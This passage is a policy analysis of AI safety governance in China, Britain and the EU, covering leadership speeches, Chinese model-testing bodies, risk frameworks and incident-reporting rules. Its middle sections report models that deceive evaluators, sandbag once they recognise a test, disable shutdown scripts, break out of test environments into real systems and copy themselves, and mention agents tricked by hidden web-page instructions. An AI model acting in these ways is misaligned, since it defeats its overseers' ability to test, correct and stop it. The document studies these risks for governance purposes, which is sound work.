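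The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025. At these sessions, which take place roughly every six weeks, an expert lectures to the party's leaders and Xi gives a speech. The official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about chips, data, talent and the use of AI in industry. In the one paragraph on risk, Xi speaks of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

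Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told DigiChina that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They also thought it unusual for such a summary to include a whole paragraph on safety. Xi did not name a technology or describe a scenario, so it is unclear whether he was referring to loss of control. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention language models, agents or general-purpose AI, and the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was known for older work on computer vision.

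The phrase about monitoring, warning and emergencies may reflect the influence of the experts behind CnAISDA. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that the phrase resembled documents these experts had circulated. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) also says that they may have influenced Xi's speech. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in Chinese ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan. Officials could therefore have drafted the phrase from their own documents, so it is weak evidence that scientists concerned about catastrophe had persuaded the leadership.

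In May 2025 the government published a white paper on national security that restated the comprehensive concept and kept political security as the fundamental task. That October, the party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should build up its national security capacity, alongside fields such as data, biology and space. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, later described better AI governance as part of carrying out the plan's reforms to the national security system (Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026)). The plenum decision used the same phrase about modernising that system, so AI has remained part of the doctrine from one planning document to the next.

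Xi spoke more plainly about loss of control in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026) and asked how people could ensure security once algorithms took part in decisions (Xinhua, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges*, 2026). In the same speech he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He was presumably referring to American restrictions on technology exports, since his own government defines national security more broadly than most.

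### The security minister's six risks

Chen's essay of September 2026 is the fullest public account of how a senior security official applies the doctrine to AI. He published it in the CAC's magazine. A report by a Chinese financial news site, JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), reproduces his six risks in this order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours, which threatens political security.
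2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and easier, which endangers critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users leak data to foreign AI services.
4. Some countries use their technological lead and export restrictions to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, biased data and automated decisions disrupt the way officials govern society.
6. AI changes how countries fight wars.

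Loss of control is not one of the six, though two of Chen's examples come close. He warns that outsiders could remotely take over the permissions of popular open-source agents, and that automated decisions make it hard to determine who is responsible. In the first case, however, an unauthorized person still controls the agent. The second is more about assigning blame afterward than about stopping a system that ignores its operators.

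Chen is more specific about cyberattacks, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks and describing a new stage in which AI fights AI. He seems to have come to see AI as a more urgent issue during 2026. In April he wrote in the party's theory journal about six threats to China, starting with foreign-backed subversion, but did not give AI its own category (Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026)). Five months later he devoted an entire essay to it. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes the technology investor Kevin Xu, who sees more similarities than differences between Chinese and American concerns about AI safety. Xu is probably right about cyberattacks, but few American officials would put ideology first in a list of their concerns about AI.

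To deal with these risks, Chen proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, specific AI laws and a supervision platform that would monitor risks and give early warning (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He presented the proposals as a way to carry out Xi's instructions. In Cowhig's English translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen first explains Xi's view of AI as a strategic industry and describes security as the "baseline requirement" for its development.

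### Does AI risk have an owner at the top?

The party's leaders pay attention to AI risk and have the authority to take ownership of it. Xi has spoken publicly about AI risk at least twice since the plenum, and he chairs a commission whose decisions ministries must follow. The commission's authority could matter most for sharing intelligence. The EU's AI Act does not require European intelligence services to tell the AI Office about a dangerous model. If the Ministry of State Security discovered one in China, the commission could order it to tell the CAC, and order the CAC to act. Chen published his essay in the CAC's magazine, which suggests that the ministry and the CAC are at least in contact.

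However, authority to intervene is different from a duty to do so. The comprehensive concept makes AI risk everyone's concern, but neither Xi's speeches nor the plenum decision obliges a named body to look for dangerous capabilities before a model's release. Chen's proposals are evidence of this gap. Xi called for early warning systems in April 2025, and 17 months later his security minister was still asking for a platform to provide them. Chinese ministers sometimes call publicly for work that is already under way, so officials may have made more progress than Chen's essay implies.

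Attention to political security could also crowd out attention to loss of control. China's binding AI rules grew mainly out of controls on political content, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think that priority is unlikely to change. An official who lets a chatbot insult the leadership can expect to be blamed quickly, but may never face consequences for failing to ask whether a model could copy itself. When staff are limited and a launch date is close, the official therefore has good reason to check the political answers first.

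But the party has its own reasons to fear losing control of a model. Sheehan and Singer observe that a system that escapes human control also escapes the party's. The CAC's standards committee discussed this danger at greater length in its second framework, in September 2025, which proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The committee also warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The third version, a year later, kept the basic approach of matching risks to technical remedies, according to Economic Daily's *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* (2026). Chinese experts are therefore working on catastrophic risks within the doctrine, but no binding rule gives those risks the same status as political content.

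The commission's secrecy is harder to remedy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because every government hides what its intelligence services know. But a developer that discovers an alarming ability in its own model cannot tell whether the commission would want to know, or through whom to report it. Secrecy also makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable for the result. Officials below the commission can answer to their superiors in private, which would count as accountability in Bovens's sense, but the commission's chair is the party's general secretary, who has no superior.

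At most, the commission has the final say in disputes that reach it. It could probably take charge of a crisis that Xi considered serious enough, but someone else would first have to notice the danger, understand it and persuade him. The party could show who that is by publishing which department is responsible for the AI promise in item 51. Its own decision already requires it to choose a department, and it could publish the choice without revealing anything about the commission's discussions.

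## Who tests frontier models in China

Several Chinese organisations could discover that a model is dangerous and warn the state. Some belong to the CAC or MIIT, others are state-backed laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing, and one is an independent social enterprise. No published rule appears to require them to report a model's dangerous abilities to a regulator, or to require a regulator to act if they do.

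| Organisation | Who is behind it | Part in testing |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | CAC | Writes standards and guidance |
| CNCERT, the national emergency-response centre for computer networks | CAC | Warns of weaknesses in AI software |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | MIIT | Tests models and agents against its own benchmark |
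| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The state | Tests models for catastrophic risks |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | The state | Evaluates models' safety |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Scientists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Has built a benchmark of frontier risks |
| Concordia AI | Independent | Runs a public monitor of frontier risks |
| CnAISDA | A network that includes several of these bodies | None of its own |

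### What CnAISDA is

CnAISDA is the easiest of these bodies to mistake for a Chinese AISI, partly because its founders described it as one. They launched it in February 2025 at an event that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted alongside the Paris AI Action Summit. According to the Asia Society, both institutes are members, along with the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID (an industrial research centre under MIIT).

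Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua and its website was only in English. In mid-2025 they saw no sign of a separate budget, staff or research team. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly championed the network, said it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry supported it, but thought the NDRC was one possibility.

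During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's national institute, and some had already put up websites claiming the title. The government brought the main contenders together in a network, so it did not have to choose between them. As a result, no single organisation received the money, staff and access to models that Britain gave AISI.

In a document circulated at the launch, CnAISDA called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. These were proposals for international cooperation, and CnAISDA did not specify in the document who would set or enforce the thresholds inside China.

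CnAISDA's best-documented work since then was at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It also reissued voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed through an industry alliance. AI Frontiers reports that the new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek, which had signed the original, was missing from the second round.

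Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role may be shrinking. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's planned world AI organisation would replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. That organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). CnAISDA may keep the job of comparing test methods with foreign colleagues, because an organisation of governments is a poor substitute for scientists in that work. Either way, individual laboratories would continue to test Chinese models.

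### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 and CNCERT released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. CNCERT organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer found that the contributors included research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The companies know the technology well, but regulators may use the framework to judge the same companies that helped write it.

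The framework covers nearly thirty risks, divided into flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and indirect effects on society. It pairs them with technical remedies of varying quality. For example, it warns that terrorists could learn about weapons through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Its remedy is to keep sensitive material on weapons out of the training data, which would limit what a model memorises but do much less to limit what it can look up.

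The framework warns that criminals could turn open-weight models into "malicious models", but its main remedy is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The framework addresses loss of control in its first principle for trustworthy AI, which is that people should keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes circuit breakers for extreme situations, which would serve the same purpose.

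Version 2.0 also introduced risk grades based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A model that helps run a power grid would therefore rank above the same model in a homework app. The framework calls for each sector's regulators to adapt the grades to their field.

This grading method works well for ordinary products but, like the ethics reviews, it could underrate the risk from a general-purpose chatbot with dangerous knowledge of biology. If the chatbot had few users and its developer sold it as a study aid, the second and third factors would be low, so the grade would depend on the first. An official would need a test of the model's abilities to rate that factor.

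The framework is not binding because it is a technical document from a standards committee and carries no penalties. It matters mainly as a source of later rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Labels are easy to check, but no binding standard on weapons knowledge or loss of control is publicly known. In April 2026, TC260 still listed risk grading among its priorities for new standards.

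### Version 3.0

TC260 published a third version on 14 September 2026. This time the drafters included the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, according to the state news agency's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more direct about models that misbehave, warning that a model may deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts and of others that deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test. It also describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. A regulator that accepts these warnings cannot assume that a model lacks a dangerous capability just because it scored low on a test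 for it.

The new version is still guidance, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators can measure companies against it (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A company that ignored it might therefore face harder questions from the CAC, although it would not have broken any law.

Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data and for hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. He was quoted in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website, 央广网. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Neither man said who would test models for weapons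 knowledge.

### What Chinese tests have found

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, with results in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. For each risk, its researchers asked where people would deploy a model, who or what would cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They placed the models in a green zone for manageable risk, a yellow zone for early warnings or a red zone for intolerable risk.

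No model reached the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most models were in the green zone, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were in the yellow zone. For biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone.

The laboratory updated this work in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has harder cyber scenarios and a study of agents that go wrong as they build up their own memory and tools. But it covers five areas instead of seven, and drops biological and chemical risks. The laboratory may have had good reasons, such as the danger of publishing the details. Its public findings on these risks therefore predate the update, although this is one of the areas where a government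 most needs current findings.

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes a narrower experiment, in which Pan and colleagues at Fudan University gave two open-weight models the software tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Without human help, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B created a working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. Copying files on a computer that a researcher has prepared is much easier than escaping from a guarded data centre, so the result does not show that either model could have escaped.

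Pan and colleagues concluded that both models had crossed a red line. Seven months later, in the same city, Shanghai AI Laboratory put most of the models it tested in the green zone for self-replication. The two teams had evidently set different thresholds. Both choices are defensible, but an official would have got opposite answers about whether to worry.

CAICT could in principle supply a more official answer, but it has tested less than its AI Safety Benchmark covers. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to the benchmark, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Its published results for 2025 covered only false answers and the security of coding models. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices, many of which did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. CAICT has not named the models in its published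 results, so readers cannot tell which developer has a problem, although MIIT presumably can.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beijing Institute's own benchmark, developed with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks many models over time. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

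None of these thresholds has legal force. The CAC could consider a worrying result when it assesses a service before registration, but its published requirements do not oblige it to do so, nor do they oblige a developer to withdraw a model that falls in a red zone.

### Does Beijing lack an evaluator?

The Asia Society says China has no "clearly empowered" evaluator of frontier risk, partly because the technical institutions appear to lack close working links with biosecurity experts and channels through the police ministry for testing models under classified conditions. CnAISDA has good relations with the leading developers, but its members' testers do not seem to work deep inside the developers' laboratories.

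The best evidence against this view is a working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police ministry research institute and a national centre for evaluating information security. If Zhou's researchers found something alarming, he would already know whom to tell at the CAC, MIIT and the police. At the group's first meeting, he called for it to anticipate frontier risks.

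That is a useful channel, but the group's job is to write standards. TC260's priorities for 2026 included agents, AI companions, guardrails and data protection, with no separate item on biological weapons. Its 90-page report on agents, which Concordia AI summarised, is mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. Zhou's position is also awkward because his laboratory both develops and tests models.

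The CAC can hold up a service offered to the public and has CNCERT to advise it, so it is arguably also the empowered evaluator. But CNCERT is known for network security. When the agent software OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the software into leaking data, then wrote separate guidance for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. This work was quick and practical, but it doesn't show that CNCERT can judge whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen.

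China may also test models in secret. The Ministry of State Security already takes part in tests of cyber vulnerabilities, and it would have little reason to announce other tests. But Wang's complaint about missing tests suggests that any secret testing has not solved the CAC's problem.

The Chinese scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University share the Asia Society's diagnosis, at least for open-weight models. They argue that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of such models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre bringing together companies, safety experts and regulators, and stricter treatment of the models that would be most dangerous if misused. They do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

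The Asia Society is right if the emphasis is on "clearly empowered". China has capable testers and a regulator that can stop a launch, and they have had a regular place to meet since March 2026, but no rule connects a test result to a decision. That gap matters more in China because, as Graylin and colleagues found, the leading developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. Some of their interviewees also said that American chip restrictions left laboratories with less computing power for testing. These developers are likely to run the tests the CAC requires and do less of any other testing.

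If the CAC added frontier-risk tests to its security assessment, it would have to choose carefully which laboratories could run them, because developers have started to help write the methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has eight contributors, three of whom are employees of the Chinese company Z.AI. The CAC would also have to decide whose red line to apply.

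## Who is told and who takes charge when an AI incident happens

When an AI model causes harm or helps an attacker, the authorities will usually learn of the damage before they know AI was involved. A hospital might report that its computers have stopped working, and investigators may need days to find out whether AI played a part. Britain, the EU countries and China therefore rely mainly on arrangements they made for other emergencies. These get a report to a cyber agency or regulator quickly, but are less clear about who should deal with the company behind the model.

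### Lead departments and COBR

Britain assigns each emergency to a lead department based on the emergency's effects, and that department both plans for it and runs the first response. The health department leads on a pandemic, for example, and the energy department on a national blackout. If a cyberattack stops hospitals from treating patients, the health department is responsible for getting them working again, whatever software the attackers used.

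When one department cannot cope alone, ministers and officials meet in COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the government's crisis committee. Its membership changes with the crisis. In a "significant" emergency, the lead department can usually manage without COBR. In a "serious" one, COBR coordinates the response, and the lead department's minister often chairs it. In a "catastrophic" one, the prime minister normally takes charge. COBR has no legal powers of its own, so ministers have to use their departments' powers.

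AI fits only partly into this system. The public 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens society, and in July 2025 the government published a separate analysis of such risks. Lead departments prepare mainly for acute risks, sudden events that need an emergency response. Cyberattacks on infrastructure are acute risks, so an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid has a lead department, but there is no obvious lead for an agent that escapes from its developer and copies itself onto many companies' servers.

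DSIT was the natural choice to lead in such a case until July 2026. The Cabinet Office, which took over AI strategy and AISI, is now the most likely to lead. It might therefore have to lead the response to the AI problem while running COBR for every other department.

Assigning emergencies by their effects lets someone take charge before anyone knows the cause. It works less well if one agent disrupts hospitals, banks and railways on the same day. Three departments would each try to restore their own sector, and all three would need the same developer to cut the agent off. COBR could choose one person to speak to the company, but it would lose time if nobody had settled this beforehand.

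In an extreme case, where the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, but they lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. They could use them to make a British data centre switch off an AI agent, but would struggle to enforce such an order against a company whose computers are in the United States.

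### The 24-hour rule

Under rules from 2018, British operators of essential services have up to 72 hours to report a serious incident to their regulator. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with the NCSC receiving both. The Bill was in the House of Lords in October 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). It would also bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT under the rules. An AI developer would probably have to report only if it also ran a service the Bill covers.

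The 24 hours begin when the operator learns of the incident, which may be long after it happened. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks argues that a reporting duty will achieve little unless organisations also monitor their agents as they run. She gives the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an intrusion that took months to come to light. Her company has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but she is right that a deadline cannot help if nobody has noticed the incident.

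Baker also points out that much depends on how the law defines an "incident" and a "frontier" model. Ministers have yet to settle these definitions. Narayan said in October that changes to the Bill would cover loss of control, the reporting of near misses and the review of serious AI incidents. The Cabinet Office was more cautious the same day, promising only to "explore" stronger provisions and work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators.

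As introduced, the Bill would also let ministers direct the organisations it covers to act against a threat to national security. Without making emergency regulations, a minister could tell a British data centre to disconnect a dangerous agent. The power may be more useful in a crisis than the reporting rule, but it would not apply to developers outside the Bill's scope.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

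In November 2026 attackers targeted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and other benefits to millions of people. On 27 November the department announced that it had taken some online services down as a precaution. Martin (2026), in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*, reports that it was working with the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which helps public bodies respond to cyber threats. Regular payments continued.

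By Saturday, the department had confirmed that the incident was a deliberate attack, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Its statement described an attempt to gain unauthorised access, and some systems were still offline, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline* (2026). On Monday, Burnham told MPs that the attackers had probably used AI tools.

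The public heard about the suspected use of AI three days after the department's first announcement. Investigators may have suspected it sooner, but the department had to disconnect its services without waiting to find out whether the attackers had used an AI model, or which one.

The department seems to have stayed in charge of its own systems, with specialist help. The Prime Minister's Office did not mention COBR when it announced the later investigation and reviews. This was a reasonable way to proceed, because the attack affected one department and had not stopped benefit payments. However, the incident did little to test who would take charge, because nobody publicly identified a developer that the government needed to instruct.

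The Bill's 24-hour rule would not have applied to this attack because the Bill does not cover government services, though ministers have promised to review this exclusion. The department involved the NCSC anyway. Still, it is odd that a water company would have a legal deadline and the government's biggest-spending department would not, since public bodies are hardly a lesser risk. Earlier in 2026, as Martin notes, the government described the cyber risk to the public sector as "critically high" and admitted it would miss its 2030 target for protecting every government organisation against known weaknesses and methods of attack.

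### Preparing for agents

On 12 October, six weeks before that attack, Narayan had said that a major attack on Britain similar to the Australian breach was "likely, if not inevitable". The Cabinet Office said the NCSC, AISI and the culture department were planning for incidents involving AI agents because such incidents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for, and responding would require new expertise.

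The NCSC knows how to contain an intrusion, AISI knows the models and has contacts at their developers, and the culture department very probably holds cyber policy. A plan would need to specify who calls the developer, and who decides whether to shut an agent down at once or let it run a little longer so that investigators can trace what it has done. The October announcement left both questions open.

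Political leadership is also split among ministers. Muncaster reports that Narayan, the cyber minister and the security minister jointly lead the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, alone leads a wider programme against cyberattacks, including those that use AI. Burnham has since added his AI Cabinet Committee, which can set policy but is not a substitute for COBR in a crisis.

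Officials have made more visible progress on prevention. Two pilots with frontier AI helped them find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. Narayan also credited a central monitoring service with helping to cut the time to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight. That should reduce the number of emergencies, though eight days is still slow when an agent can exploit a weakness within hours.

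Richard Wainwright of the software company Okta wants ministers to consider kill switches for agents as part of the Bill. A switch would give COBR a specific action to order, and it would work best for an agent that runs on its developer's computers. It would do little to stop an agent built on an open-weight model that an attacker had already copied elsewhere. Someone would also need the authority to use it, since shutting down an agent that hospitals rely on could harm patients.

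### Reports to Brussels, command in the capitals

In the EU, the developer and the victim of an AI incident report it to different bodies. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or lasting damage to critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that have signed its safety chapter.

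| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. While the incident continues, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

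A company has longer to report a death than damage to a power station. One justification is that a failing grid or a stolen model can harm many more people within days, whereas it can take time to establish that a chatbot contributed to somebody's death. But even two days is a long time in a cyberattack, so the deadlines suit a regulator that wants to understand what went wrong better than an official who has to stop the attack.

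The victim's report will usually arrive before the developer's. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, hospitals, energy companies and many other organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to a national authority or response team, and Article 55 does not require those bodies to pass them to the AI Office. German officials could therefore spend several days responding to an attack before the AI Office heard about it from the developer, unless they chose to alert the office themselves.

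National governments, rather than EU institutions, take command in an emergency. They run the police, armed forces and emergency services, and each names one or more authorities to manage large cyber crises. The EU's cyber crisis plan, known as the Blueprint, links these authorities. Member states adopted its current version in June 2025.

The Blueprint works at three levels:

- National response teams exchange technical details, such as how an attacker got in, through the CSIRTs Network.
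- Crisis managers assess the wider effects together in a group called EU-CyCLONe and advise political leaders.
- Governments coordinate their decisions in the Council of the EU, under the country that holds its rotating presidency, which was Ireland in December 2026.

ENISA supports the first two groups. It can help them build a shared understanding of a crisis but cannot tell a government what to do.

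This arrangement suits damage that each country can repair at home. But an agent might disrupt railways in Germany, Austria and Italy at once. Although each government could disconnect its own railway, all three would need help from the same developer. Germany might want the agent shut down immediately, while Italy might want it to run for another hour so that police could trace its other targets. EU-CyCLONe could help them agree on a joint request to the developer, but could not impose one.

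The Commission could order the developer to restrict the model, and it can shorten the usual procedure in urgent cases. But it would be acting as a market regulator, concerned more with the model's sale in the EU than with the state of the railways. Member states could reduce the confusion by agreeing in advance that one official, perhaps in the AI Office, would contact the developer for all of them. They could still keep command of their own emergency services.

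### China's one-hour rule and its emergency plan

Chinese organisations have much less time to report. Since November 2025, CAC rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report a relatively serious cyber incident to their supervising department and the police within one hour. Most other companies have four hours to tell the CAC's provincial office. For the most serious incidents at critical infrastructure, the supervising department then has half an hour to inform the CAC and the public security ministry. An incident counts as relatively serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of over 5 million yuan.

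Operators can report the basic facts first and explain the cause later, because an hour is rarely enough to find out which model was responsible. Under the rules, organisations that hide an incident face heavier punishment, while those that took proper precautions and reported on time can receive leniency. These incentives matter in a political system where people have good reason to keep bad news from their superiors.

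The rules cover software faults as well as deliberate attacks, so a company would have to report serious damage to its network even if an AI agent had caused it without anyone's instructions. They would not cover a chatbot that told someone how to make a pathogen, because that would not damage a network. China's reporting system is therefore fastest for network damage, which cyber agencies already understand.

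China's response to an incident would fall under the national emergency plan that the party and the State Council issued in February 2025 to replace a 2006 version. The plan mentions AI safety alongside more familiar hazards, which gives officials a reason to include AI in their monitoring. But it keeps the four broad categories of natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order, and an AI incident would have to fit into one of them. As in Britain, who leads would depend largely on the incident's effects, so health authorities would respond to an epidemic even if a chatbot had helped to start it.

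The party's central leadership has overall authority under the plan, and the State Council directs the national response. Local governments normally take charge first. Provinces handle more serious cases, and the State Council steps in when a province cannot cope. For cyber incidents, a separate plan from 2017 puts the CAC in charge of coordination and provides for a national command headquarters if necessary. So the CAC would probably coordinate the response to an AI agent spreading between computers, at least at first.

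Local command is sensible for a flood but awkward for an incident caused by an AI agent, which can involve several places at once. A company in Shanghai might suffer the damage while the agent ran in a data centre in Guizhou, on a model from a developer in Beijing. Three local governments would each have to deal with part of the incident, and the CAC would have to coordinate them. It would also need help from MIIT, which supervises the telecoms networks.

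As a last resort, the Chinese government can temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident. The Cybersecurity Law allows this with the State Council's approval. The restrictions might cut off an agent even if its developer refused to help, but they would also disconnect the area's hospitals and businesses, so officials would need to be fairly sure that the agent was the greater danger.

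### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Most of these reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong. Governments would benefit even more from hearing about a danger before anyone has exploited it, and the US government got such a warning in late 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They mention no other government.

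| Who learned | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Before 2 December; exact date secret | From the companies |
| Britain's NCSC | By 3 December; exact date not public | From its American partner, through classified channels |
| European Commission | By 3 December | No earlier private warning is publicly known |
| Chinese government | Probably by 2 or 3 December | At the latest, from the public American announcement |

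Three American agencies announced the discoveries on 2 December in a statement that did not name any company (Robinson, 2026, *NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say AI firms disclosed*). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that does not have these weaknesses.

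The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use, but he would not identify the algorithms. When journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse replied that those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Burnham's office also agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

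Britain's close intelligence relationship with the United States evidently helped, since the NCSC knew enough to vouch for the discovery. But the warning came from one intelligence partner to another, and there is no public evidence that AISI's access agreements with the same two companies played any part. If the NSA had decided to wait, neither the NCSC nor AISI would have had a legal right to hear about the weaknesses from the companies.

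The Commission had even less to rely on. Its spokesperson told journalists on 3 December that it shared the NSA's concerns and wanted the EU to adopt its planned Quantum Act quickly (HuffPost Greece, *Κομισιόν*, 2026). German cyber authorities did not rule out shortening their own deadlines for switching to new encryption (Claessens, *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, 2026). The NSA may have privately warned some national agencies, as it did the NCSC, but those agencies would have had no duty to pass the warning on to the Commission.

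Article 55 of the AI Act did not require the companies to report what they had found, because a weakness is not a serious incident until it leads to harm. The companies could also have argued that the Act did not yet apply to the models, which were unreleased. A company that sells models throughout the EU can therefore learn from an unreleased model that European encryption is vulnerable and have no clear legal duty to tell any European authority.

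There were good reasons to tell the US government first. Both companies are American, the NSA has some of the world's best codebreakers, and each person who knows of a weakness makes a leak more likely. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat to the public, and the NCSC kept its existing end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. A few weeks' delay may have done Britain and the EU very little harm in this case.

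Neither could judge this for itself. The NSA also gathers intelligence and breaks codes, so it might have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than its allies would like. There is no public evidence that it did so here, but *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials fear having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of whether their infrastructure is secure.

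China had little reason to expect a private warning from Washington, but it may not have needed one. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's state security minister had written in September that some countries and organisations could already find weaknesses quickly and in large numbers. MiniMax's M4 model could also break some modern encryption schemes, though it is not public whether these were the ones that worried the Americans.

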